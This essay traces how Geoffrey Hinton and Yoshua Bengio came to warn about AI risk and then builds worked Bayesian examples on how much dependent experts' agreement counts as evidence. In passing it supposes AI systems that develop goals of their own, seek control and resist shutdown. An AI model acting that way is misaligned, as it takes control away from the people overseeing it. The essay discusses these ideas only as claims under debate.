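Krueger has published his opening message but not Bengio's answers, and he remembers those answers as someone who was arguing against them. He says Bengio blamed the worry on people reading too much science fiction, and objected in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Krueger tells this story to show how bad the counter-arguments were, but the whale objection is reasonable if Bengio meant that size alone doesn't make a brain more intelligent. On that view, larger neural networks were nothing to fear until someone discovered what else intelligence requires, a belief that GPT-4 undermined in 2023.

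Bengio gave a less flattering account of himself in an autumn 2023 interview with Lovely, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He said he had first met the idea about a decade earlier and knew that Krueger was very concerned, but "didn't really pay too much attention". His eleven emails show that he paid some attention, so he probably argued for a few weeks and then let the matter drop. He also told Lovely that he, like many people, hadn't wanted to look in uncomfortable places.

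Many other researchers shared his attitude. He guessed that about 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to take any interest in the question. In 2016 a Washington think tank gave its mock Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. A few months later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In that climate, a researcher could dismiss the argument without thinking about it.

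### A grant, a conference and a book

By 2017 Bengio's attitude had softened. That year Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.4 million over four years for research at Mila on risks from advanced AI. Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University received the rest. Krueger's CV lists the grant as one he helped to source. Open Philanthropy's account doesn't mention him, but its staff had talked to Bengio and "several of his students" while getting to know machine learning researchers.

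Commenters on a forum post, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, discussed who deserved the credit. One had spoken to Bengio about three years earlier, found him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue", and thought that year's Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another wrote that Krueger ran AI safety meetups at Mila and had "played a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested. Both reports are second-hand and come from people who were pleased with the result, but they were written at the time, and both may be right.

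However, Bengio had only come to think that AI safety deserved some research. Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own, but a funder explaining a grant has reason to stress agreement. By then "AI safety" also included a good deal of engineering that people could do without being alarmed about AI. If Bengio had shared Krueger's sense of urgency in 2017, he would hardly have written in 2023 that he had been content to continue his own research.

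The grant weakens any argument that uses dates to rule out the influence of money. Steinhardt and Krueger had expressed their concern before the networks' funders supported their laboratories, but Bengio accepted the grant, from Open Philanthropy, six years before he expressed his. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about his research plan, and it hoped to reach "a greater degree of mutual understanding" with him through regular talks. It expected not to renew the grant in 2020 if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. It had picked him partly because many talented researchers passed through his lab, which made him well placed to bring others into the field. This attempt to cultivate him was at least as deliberate as any on record for the three younger professors.

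The attempt doesn't seem to have changed Bengio's view of the danger, since he didn't change his forecast until ChatGPT appeared. He also didn't need the money much. Open Philanthropy already considered Mila fairly well funded, and Bengio had said he could productively use only $400,000 a year on safety. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* lists another $2 million over two years for the institute. These grants give an institute a good reason to keep a safety programme going, but they don't explain why its founder decided in early 2023 that his life's work might be dangerous.

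In 2019 Bengio read the preprint of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective will pursue it even where it leaves out something people care about, and that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Until then, Bengio told Lovely, he might have said that people would simply build clever machines to do as they were told. The book made him see that this was harder than it sounded. When his forecast changed in 2023, he combined two thoughts ("one plus one equals two"): nobody knew how to make AI safe, and it might arrive in five years.

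This is the clearest explanation either pioneer has given of how an old argument and new evidence together changed his mind. Krueger, and later Russell, had already given him the argument about safety when OpenAI's models provided the evidence about timing.

### Hinton's conversation with Bostrom

Hinton had early contact with the argument in 2015, at a Royal Society conference in London where he gave the keynote and Bostrom also spoke. Raffi Khatchadourian of The New Yorker, who was writing a profile of Bostrom, found the two men talking as the event wound down.

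Earlier that day Bostrom had complained that some people think controlling AI is probably hopeless, others think the problem will solve itself, and both camps conclude that nobody needs to do anything now. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton answered that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

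Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but he thought there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine eight years before he went public with his warning. By the time he did, he had moved his forecast for such a machine from 2070 at the earliest to perhaps 5 to 20 years away. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that the warning had such force because "What you rarely see is someone changing sides". Hinton had changed sides only on the timing, so if his change of mind is a reason to give the warning extra weight, it applies to the forecast and not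 to the claim about control.

Hinton may have taken some of his pessimism from Bostrom, since he borrowed Bostrom's word for the hopeless camp. But people can easily think of the comparison with parents without reading philosophy, and he may well have held the view for years. His exception for mothers and babies resembles the hope he has expressed more recently that designers could make AI systems that care about people.

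### How Russell and Grosse became concerned

Russell was a leading AI researcher long before EA or LessWrong existed. Near the end of the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded. Bengio asked his colleagues the same question at the end of his 2023 essay.

By 2015 Russell was one of Bostrom's "most vocal supporters in A.I.", according to The New Yorker, and he had been studying the physicists who lived through the arrival of nuclear weapons. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. Russell told AI researchers this story to warn them that a breakthrough can come overnight. He also said that nearly all the colleagues he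 talked to were seeing progress they hadn't expected, such as a four-legged robot that kept its balance when kicked.

Bostrom's book gave Russell an ally and probably a sharper version of the argument. Russell was already speaking publicly about the risk before he founded the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy supports, so the networks' money came later. The networks probably strengthened a concern he already had.

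Roger Grosse, the Toronto researcher who encouraged Hinton to speak out, has said less about how he came to AI safety himself. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Roger Grosse*, from his time as an assistant professor, he writes that no earlier technology "deliberately pursued long-term goals that may be at odds with our own". He planned to work on safety as much as he could without lowering the quality of his research. He doesn't mention who persuaded him, if anyone did. One of his planned topics was "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that have developed goals of their own. Researchers at and around MIRI coined the term in 2019, so Grosse knew the networks' work by the time he wrote the profile.

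By the end of 2023 Grosse was also working for Anthropic. On his home page, he explains his move into alignment by "how fast AI is progressing", much as the pioneers explain theirs. He had clearly read people in the networks and chosen to work with some of them, but this doesn't show that they convinced him.

### Encouragement in March 2023

In his 2024 interview with Thompson, Hinton named one of the frightened people who encouraged him to go public. Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript gives the name as "Roger Gross". Toronto Life had reported several months before the interview that Grosse "urged Hinton to speak up about his concerns", so Hinton almost certainly meant Grosse. But the magazine may also have got the story from Hinton, in which case he is still our only source.

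If Hinton's dates are right, he was afraid before these conversations began, so Grosse didn't cause his fear. Aaron Brindle, who had long handled Hinton's press at Google, gently cautioned him against joining the doomsayers because it could overshadow everything else he had achieved. Hinton told Toronto Life that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to "squander it", because you can't take it with you when you die.

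Others at Toronto may also have encouraged Hinton, since he mentioned Grosse only as an example. David Duvenaud had been specialising in AI safety there for a year or more, and had worried that he would lose opportunities and that his students would find it harder to get jobs. In November 2023 Hinton advised students to "Work on AI safety" and pointed to Grosse's and Duvenaud's research, according to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. No published account includes Duvenaud in the March 2023 conversations.

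Encouraging scientists to speak out can mislead the public even when it changes no scientist's mind. If worried scientists urge one another to speak and unworried ones don't, newspapers will quote a group that is more worried than the field as a whole.

Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but Hinton refused to. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (Rothman, 2023) quotes Hinton as saying that "China's not going to stop developing it for six months". If the two men had simply been following a campaign, they would probably have made the same choice.

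### What Hinton and Bengio took from each other

Bengio credits Hinton's May 2023 talk for the argument about digital copies. Bengio had already signed the pause letter by then, so the argument can't have started his worry, though it probably added to it.

There is less evidence that Bengio influenced Hinton. Hinton probably knew by the time he resigned that Bengio had signed the pause letter, and knowing that another Turing Award winner had already spoken out may have made it easier for him to do so. But Hinton told CBS that extinction was "not inconceivable" at about the time the letter appeared, and he has never named Bengio among the people who persuaded him.

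Toronto Life's reporter asked Hinton whom an ordinary person should believe, given that Yann LeCun disagreed with him and Bengio. "I would go for the supermajority," he said. He was joking, but many people do count the pioneers as two votes to one. By then Bengio had taken part of his case from Hinton, so their votes weren't entirely independent. In October the two men were listed first on a joint paper on AI risk.

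### The statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* presents the statement as the Center's own. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it. These accounts may both be true, since Krueger could have proposed the statement and the Center could have gathered the signatures, but the claim that he initiated it rests on his own testimony.

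The organisers wrote in the preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that they wanted the statement to overcome this obstacle (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). More than 350 people working in AI signed it (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). The one-sentence statement contains no policy, probability or date, and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. This left signatories very little to object to, and Hinton, who had turned down a specific demand for a pause, could sign it.

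The statement can't have persuaded Hinton or Bengio, because both had already gone public with their concerns. Hinton's resignation had been front-page news four weeks earlier, and he and Bengio probably brought the statement more attention than it brought them. Krueger had been pressing its claim on Bengio since about 2015, but Bengio's signature doesn't show that Krueger had persuaded him.

### Less independent, or harder to persuade?

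The table sorts the main contacts by what each one provided. Where the evidence is a recollection, it may be tidier than the event.

| Date | Contact | What it provided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About early 2015 | Krueger to Bengio | Argument | Krueger's email from the time |
| 2015 | Bostrom and Hinton | Argument, though Hinton may already have held it | The New Yorker, from the time |
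| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to Bengio | Money, and contact with safety researchers | Open Philanthropy, from the time |
| 2019 | Russell to Bengio | Argument | Bengio's recollection |
| March 2023 | Grosse and others to Hinton | Encouragement | Hinton's recollection |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute to Bengio | Platform | The letter he signed |
| May 2023 | Hinton to Bengio | Argument about digital copies | Bengio's essay, three months later |
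| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, and Krueger by his account, to both | Platform | The statement they signed |

A sceptic can use this list to argue that the pioneers are less independent than their admirers suppose. Bengio learned why a capable AI might be hard to control from Krueger and Russell. Krueger had learned his version of the argument partly from obscure parts of the internet, and Russell was one of Bostrom's allies. Bengio may have inherited any mistake in their shared reasoning, and his agreement doesn't show that he would have reached that reasoning by himself.

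Someone who trusts the pioneers can reply that Bengio heard the argument for years, from a persistent student and with a grant attached, without becoming alarmed, and that an easily led person would have given in sooner. On this reading, something other than social pressure must have changed his mind, and the obvious candidate is the evidence from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The date of Bengio's change of mind supports this reply. Suppose pressure from worried people was certain to change his mind between 2015 and 2023, and was equally likely to do so in any of those nine years. The chance of its happening in 2023 would be one in nine, or about 11%. If new language models changed his mind, 2023 was a much likelier year, though not a certain one, since GPT-3 had come out in 2020 and hadn't changed his timetable. If we put that chance at 70%, a change in 2023 is about six times as likely if the models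 moved him as it is if the pressure did. The true ratio is probably lower, because the pressure wasn't constant. More of his colleagues were frightened in the spring of 2023 than ever before, largely because they had seen the same models.

But the date only helps to explain why Bengio changed his mind. His years of resistance would also count in favour of the argument if he had spent them trying to refute it, but by his own account he mostly looked away. Hinton didn't resist the argument about control, at least from 2015. Both men had resisted a short timetable for advanced AI. They came to accept one because of what they saw machines do, in a field where they had decades of experience, and the AI safety networks had little to do with it.

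LeCun's case shows that contact with worried people doesn't always make someone worried. He had been Hinton's student and collaborator, and he knew the argument well enough to answer it. He told Rothman that the desire to dominate "has nothing to do with intelligence" and that it would be relatively easy to give AI systems objectives that match ours. Both points directly address the claim about control, which neither Hinton nor Bengio seems to have examined closely before 2023.

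Bengio's eleven replies to the mailing list would show how closely he examined the argument. If they include a serious attempt to refute the passage about shutdown that Krueger had copied out, his later acceptance is stronger evidence than he suggests. If they are mostly about whales and timetables, he accepted that part of the argument in 2023 largely because he no longer had a reason to put off thinking about it.

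## When does one expert's agreement add evidence to another's?

Bengio encountered the argument about controlling AI through Krueger and Russell, so someone who has already heard it from them needs to know how much Bengio's agreement adds as evidence. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the more general problem of how people who can't judge a subject themselves should decide which experts to trust.

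Goldman shows how counting the people who agree can mislead. Imagine a guru with thousands of followers who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them. Similarly, the fourth person to repeat a rumour gives no new reason to believe it if all four passed it on without checking.

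Few scientists are followers of that sort, but most have heard of each other, so a listener needs a way to estimate how much evidence a partly dependent opinion adds.

### A worked example

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone comments on it. An expert, Ada, affirms it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from AI.

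Among 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. Ada would affirm 60 of the true ones (100 × 0.6) and 180 of the false ones (900 × 0.2). Of the 240 claims she affirms, 60 are true, so her affirming a claim raises its probability from 10% to 25%.

Ben, who is as good a judge as Ada, then agrees with her. The value of his agreement depends on how he reached it:

- If Ben judges independently, he affirms 36 of the 60 true claims (60 × 0.6) and 36 of the 180 false ones (180 × 0.2). Half of the 72 claims that both affirm are true, so the probability rises to 50%.
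- If Ben always copies Ada, he affirms all 60 true claims and all 180 false ones, and the probability stays at 25%.
- If Ben copies Ada half the time, and nobody can tell when, he affirms a true claim that she has affirmed with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. For a false claim the figure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both then affirm 48 true claims and 108 false ones, and 48/156 is about 31%.

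If Ben copies Ada half the time, his agreement loses much more than half its value as evidence. It adds 6 percentage points instead of 25, because copying makes him endorse many of Ada's mistakes.

Goldman's argument rests on the formula behind these results. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is:

[P(Ada affirms | true) / P(Ada affirms | false)] × [P(Ben affirms | Ada affirms, true) / P(Ben affirms | Ada affirms, false)]

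If Ben always copies Ada, the top and bottom of the right-hand fraction are both 1, so the fraction doesn't change the result. Goldman points out that the fraction also has no effect when Ben is equally likely to follow Ada whether she is right or wrong. If he follows her 40% of the time, for example, both affirm 24 true claims and 72 false ones, and the probability is still 25%. Ben can't tell when Ada is wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence, even though he doesn't always copy her. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector".

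Two experts are independent, in the sense used here, if once we know whether the claim is true, one expert's opinion gives no further clue to the other's. Independent experts can still agree often. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* considers two people who are each right five times out of six. Even if they have never met, they must agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. So agreement alone is poor evidence of copying, and a critic needs to show that the two experts would make the same mistakes.

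Experts' reliability is therefore a separate question from how much they depend on each other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) treats this as established by decades of research on combining forecasts. Even if Bengio is one of the best judges of AI alive, his agreement may add little evidence on a point he took from someone the listener has already heard.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

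Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is false in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alexandra (2014) explains one of his main reasons in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book of that name. The reason is what Coady calls meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who knows a subject. Most climate scientists, for example, rely on colleagues for results outside their own speciality, but they are good at choosing which colleagues to rely on.

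Suppose now that experts like Ada come in two equally common types. Sound experts affirm 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while cranks affirm 30% of claims, true or false. A listener who can't tell which type Ada is should expect her to affirm 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, as before. Ben never studies the claims himself, but he can always spot a crank, and he follows Ada only if she is sound. He therefore joins her in affirming 45 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones. His agreement raises the probability that a claim is true to 50%, as much as if he had judged the claim independently.

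Coady is right that someone can add evidence even if they take their opinion entirely from another person. But this is compatible with Goldman's formula, because Ben agrees with 45 of the 60 true claims that experts like Ada affirm and only 45 of the 180 false ones. Further followers also soon add little or nothing. Once Ben has shown that Ada is sound, another equally good judge of character adds nothing. If the judges are imperfect, several are better than one, but they can never raise the probability that her claim is true above 50%.

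A computer scientist who sides with Hinton against LeCun has chosen between two people who both know the subject very well. Their agreement with Hinton adds some evidence if they are good at judging between experts. A student who has only encountered one side hasn't made that choice, so their agreement doesn't add evidence in this way.

People also need some way to learn whom to trust, a point Alexandra makes about rumours. Coady thinks rumours usually become more credible as they spread, because people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. Alexandra replies that people who share a false belief will find other falsehoods plausible, as medieval antisemites did when they spread stories of Jews murdering Christian children. But workplace rumours are often accurate, because employees badly want the truth, somebody usually knows the facts, and colleagues remember who misled them.

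People who predict an AI catastrophe get very little feedback on whether they are right. Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best guide to which experts to trust, since anyone can check whether a predicted eclipse happens. But no one can check a prediction of extinction in time to use the result. Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check, so people can learn whose forecasts to trust. However, someone who forecasts capabilities well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether people will keep control of AI.

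### Followers who check

In "Disagreement and Belief Dependence", Jennifer Lackey replies to Goldman by considering people who think about what they are told. She attacks the assumption that several equally qualified people who disagree with you count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent of each other (described in Christensen and Lackey's 2013 *Introduction* to the same book). According to Barnett, Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from those who depend on it "autonomously", by assessing its reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing its claims with what they already know. She agrees that people who parrot a source add no evidence, but attributes this to their irrationality rather than their dependence.

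Suppose Ben reads Ada's reasoning and looks for errors. Barnett gives a checker like this a 50% chance of finding a mistake. If Ben never rejects a correct claim, he keeps all 60 of Ada's true claims and rejects 90 of her 180 false ones, so a claim they agree on has a 60/150, or 40%, chance of being true. That chance would rise to 50%, the same as for an independent judge, if he caught two-thirds of her mistakes, and to 62.5% if he caught 80%.

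A dependent expert can therefore add more evidence than an independent one. Working alone, Ben would miss 40% of the true claims and accept 20% of the false ones. Working from Ada's reasoning, he keeps what she got right and only has to find her mistakes. Goldman allows for this too, mentioning someone who hears another expert's reasons, thinks of objections the other never considered, and answers them. He and Lackey disagree mostly about how to describe such people.

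| How Ben comes to agree | True claims both affirm | False claims both affirm | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Always copies | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Copies half the time | 48 | 108 | 31% |
| Follows only sound experts | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Checks, and catches half of the mistakes | 60 | 90 | 40% |

Barnett accepts much of what Lackey says but thinks that dependence still matters. On his account, an opinion adds nothing if a listener could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. If Ben spends a week checking Ada's work but we know that he never changes an answer, his agreement adds no evidence. When Ben vouches for Ada, the evidence is his good opinion of her, which would count just as much if he never said whether he agreed with her answer.

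But an unpredictable opinion adds evidence only if the unpredictable part depends on the truth. Barnett imagines a student who copies a classmate's answer unless a die lands on six, in which case the student writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what the student will write, but the answer adds no evidence to the classmate's, because the only new information in it is about the die.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, similarly distinguishes deferring to a colleague from finding the colleague's reasons convincing. If Jill explains an argument to Iris, and Iris tests it against her own knowledge before accepting it, their opinions are no longer statistically independent, but Iris has still thought for herself. Bengio is in Iris's position with Hinton's argument about digital copies, since he was well able to check each step.

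Wright also examines the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's attempt to prove that agreement is stronger evidence when the experts are more autonomous. Experts who influence each other agree more often, and Dellsén's assumptions imply that all the extra agreement comes when the claim is false. If it all came when the claim was true, agreement would be stronger evidence when the experts were less autonomous. So the mathematics alone can't determine whether influence strengthens or weakens the evidence. That depends on whether experts use their contact with each other to find mistakes or to pass them on.

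### What ten experts are worth

When several experts each give a numerical estimate, such as the year in which they expect human-level AI, there is a simple formula for how much their dependence costs. Let *v* be the variance of each expert's error, meaning its average squared size if the experts are right on average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* independent estimates has an error variance of *v*/*n*. If the errors are correlated, it is:

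*v* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

To find how many independent experts would do equally well, set this equal to *v*/*m* and solve for *m*:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same expression for experts who give probabilities. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. A hundred such experts count as 1.98. The limit is 1/*r*, so no number of them would count as more than 2. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains the limit by splitting the error into a part specific to each expert, which shrinks as more experts join, and a part they share, which stays the same size.

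The formula also applies to likelihood ratios. *Tell Me Why* (2025) considers experts who each have private evidence for or against a claim, where the evidence is correlated. The correct method is to add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and divide the sum by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Suppose ten experts each have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If their evidence is independent, the combined ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which raises a 10% probability to above 99.9%. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined ratio is only about 7.4, which raises the probability to 45%, less than the 50% that two independent experts would produce.

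All of this relies on strong assumptions. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) states two of them, that every expert is equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. *Tell Me Why* also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve, so its results don't carry over exactly to experts who answer yes or no.

In real groups, some experts' errors are usually more closely correlated than others'. Suppose nine experts trained together and have errors correlated at 0.8, while a tenth has no connection with them. The nine count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.8), or about 1.2 experts, and the outsider counts as one, so a listener should give the outsider 45% of the weight. Applying the formula to all ten with their average correlation of 0.64 would miss the outsider's greater weight and value the group at 1.5 experts instead of 2.2. For the same reason, Goldman says a small group can outweigh a larger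 one if its members are more reliable or more independent, and he wouldn't believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

The hardest number to find is *r*, because it measures whether experts make the same errors, and we can't identify errors about extinction without knowing the right answer. If *r* were 0.1 instead of 0.5, ten experts would count as 5.3 independent experts instead of 1.8. The formula is a good guide to how quickly extra names stop mattering, but nobody can use it to calculate how many independent experts the signatories of a letter are worth.

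The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows nothing about the links between experts should treat them as independent until there is a reason not to. Goldman replied that experts in the same field are very often influenced by some third person, so independence is a poor starting assumption. Goldman is surely right about AI, where the same few books, systems and people keep turning up.

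### Copying, shared evidence and recruitment

Copying a conclusion is the simplest cause of dependence, and it can be reasonable. Coady discusses what economists call information cascades, in which each newcomer sees what others have chosen and sensibly follows them, without voicing any private doubts. The harm is that the public never hears those doubts. If a researcher who is unsure about extinction risk signs a statement because Hinton signed it, readers see another signature but don't learn that the signer was unsure.

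People can also agree because they have seen the same evidence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say there will be a storm. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend passes on a forecast correctly about 80% of the time. If the probability of a storm starts at 50%, Alex's report raises it to 68%. Jessie's report then raises it to 82% if the two heard different forecasts, and to 76% if they heard the same one.

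So Jessie is useful even when the evidence is shared, because she helps confirm what the forecast was. But a hundred friends who had all heard that forecast could only make us certain of what it was. Since it would still be wrong one time in five, the probability could never rise above 80%, whereas separate forecasts could raise it further.

Hinton and Bengio both reacted to the same few language models. Their agreement helps confirm that the models were impressive. It is weaker evidence that human-level AI is close, because if GPT-4's fluency misled one of them about that, it could easily have misled the other. Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend to overlook this sort of redundancy, though they are better at judging the effects of a shared background.

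A shared way of reasoning can have the same effect even among people who have never met. Barnett imagines that millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while one person, Dawn, looks at how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says the chicken is female and the millions say it is male, a bystander should think the two sexes equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of the same test. AI researchers may likewise agree because they all learned to ask what a system with a fixed goal would do, and they will all be wrong if that is a poor way to predict how real systems behave.

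Pilditch and colleagues warn that such calculations soon fail in real social networks. Suppose we hear about the storm only from Danny, who has spoken to both Alex and Jessie. Danny's report should count for less if Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast. But the standard Bayesian model gives the same answer either way, unless the modeller has already decided how much Danny should allow for the overlap. Most of the public is in this position with AI. People read in a newspaper that leading scientists are worried, but can't tell whether the journalist noticed how often those scientists talk to each other.

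Recruitment can weaken experts' agreement as evidence more than either copying or shared evidence can. Ada's testimony keeps its full value when Ben copies her, but if an organiser recruits people because they already agree, every opinion may lose its value, including the first.

Suppose 1,000 experts each consider a claim alone, and about 600 will affirm it if it is true and about 200 if it is false. A conference organiser then fills a panel with ten experts who affirm it. Enough are available either way, so the audience will see ten experts in agreement whether the claim is true or false, and the panel's likelihood ratio is 1. If the organiser had picked ten experts at random and all ten had affirmed the claim, the ratio would have been 59,049, even if they had reasoned no more carefully than the chosen panel.

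Selection is usually partial. Suppose the organiser reserves a share *s* of the seats for people who already agree and fills the rest at random. A speaker then affirms the claim with probability *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.6 if it is true, and *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for one speaker's agreement is 3 with no reserved seats, 1.33 (0.8/0.6) with half reserved, and 1.04 with nine-tenths reserved.

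An audience that learns the organiser had 600 people to choose from, not 200, recovers most of the information missing from the panel. For the same reason, it helps to know how many people declined to sign an open letter, though campaigners seldom publish that number. We learn almost nothing from hearing that the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellows worry about existential risk, because the fellowship is for people who already plan to work on it.

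Goldman's account of academic credentials raises the same problem. In his account, established experts certify students who have mastered the field's methods and know or believe what the field regards as its basic facts. This is harmless when those facts are well tested. But if supervisors in AI safety prefer students who think AI is dangerous, agreement among their graduates partly reflects that preference.

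Some people also become experts because of views they already hold. Krueger went into AI because he was already worried, so his being a worried expert is less informative than it sounds. His later experience still counts if it could have changed his mind. Suppose someone who enters the field worried has a 95% chance of still being worried ten years later if the worry is justified, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Staying worried is then weak evidence that the worry is justified, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. Losing the worry is much stronger evidence that it isn't, with a ratio of 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. So a listener could learn more from one person who studied the problem and stopped worrying than from several who stayed worried.

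### Is it a fallacy to ask where a belief came from?

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may object that these arguments commit the genetic fallacy, which is treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false. Some critics do commit this fallacy. The argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek control is no weaker if people on web forums made it first, because readers can check each step without knowing who taught it to whom.

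When a campaigner tells a senator that Hinton and Bengio are frightened, the campaigner is offering their belief itself as evidence. It is good evidence only if they would have been less likely to hold it had it been false, and judging that requires asking how they came to hold it. Goldman gives the example of sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You no longer have a reason to believe the descriptions, though they may still be true.

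In the worked example, a listener who finds out that Ben merely copied Ada should go back from 50% to 25%. If the listener then finds out that Ada would have affirmed the claim whatever the facts, they should go back to 10%, their starting point. Going lower would take evidence against the claim itself, which the experts' biographies can't provide. A critic who concludes that AI risk is imaginary because a professor learned about it from effective altruists has committed the fallacy.

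Contact with effective altruists doesn't show that the professor's testimony is worthless. To establish that, a critic would have to show that the professor would probably have become worried even if there had been nothing to worry about. A student whose friends teach them to look for flaws in arguments may be harder to fool than one who has never heard the subject discussed.

Defenders who cite Hinton's Turing Award or his decades of work on neural networks are saying that his belief has a good origin. If they use his biography as a reason to believe him, they also have to let other people use it as a reason for caution.

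Most listeners can check only some parts of a case, and where the experts got their views matters a great deal only for the parts listeners can't check. With a little patience, someone with no training can follow why identical digital copies can pool what they learn. But that person can't check whether human-level AI is five years away or fifty, and has to trust somebody.

### People with reasons to doubt

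The same test applies to researchers who say the danger is exaggerated. Suppose Ada denies every claim she doesn't affirm. She would deny 40 of the 100 true claims and 720 of the 900 false ones, so her denial lowers the probability that a claim is true from 10% to about 5%.

Now suppose that Ada works for a company that dislikes alarm, and so she denies half of the claims she would otherwise have affirmed. She denies 70 true claims and 810 false ones, so her denial lowers the probability that a claim is true only to 8%. She still affirms 30 true claims and 90 false ones, so a claim she affirms has a 25% probability of being true, the same as before. The pressure makes her denials weaker evidence without weakening her warnings.

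Pressure to worry has the opposite effect. If a grant leads Ada to affirm half of the claims she would otherwise have denied, her affirmation raises the probability only to 13%, but her denial still lowers it to 5%. So a listener should pay particular attention to a company's researcher who warns of catastrophe, and to someone with an EA grant who thinks catastrophe very unlikely. This assumes that the pressure is the same whether or not the claim is true, and that nobody rewards the speaker for dissenting, though newspapers often do.

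Money can be linked to what experts conclude. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap may reflect companies choosing to fund studies of their better drugs, rather than bias. Even so, a reader who knew only that a drug company had sponsored a study could have guessed that its conclusion wouldn't be unfavourable and been right 95% of the time.

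In AI it is often harder to tell which way financial interests bias people's views. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies need, so he has an obvious interest in calling Hinton's estimate unscientific. LeCun ran AI research for years at Meta, which had a commercial interest in light regulation. But if AI companies profit from talk of danger, as some critics think, their employees have a motive to exaggerate the risk. LeCun has also given reasons for his view, and anyone can assess his argument about intelligence and the desire to dominate without knowing who employed him.

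Career concerns and colleagues probably influenced researchers' views on AI safety more than employers did, at least until 2023, because few researchers took the subject seriously and raising it could harm a career. In 2015, it was predictable that almost any researcher would dismiss the control problem, so those dismissals were very weak evidence. Doubts about timing were better founded because they rested on what AI systems could do at the time.

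The incentives have become more mixed since then. AI safety now offers grants, prestige and competitive training programmes, so a new professor who warns of extinction in 2026 risks less than Krueger did when he emailed his research group. But doubters can now find powerful allies in Washington.

Goldman thinks that a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest to detect, because the people best able to expose it have it too. Members of a field may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. AI safety researchers need funders to believe the danger is real, while researchers who build AI systems would much rather believe their life's work is harmless. Each group is better placed to notice the other's bias than its own.

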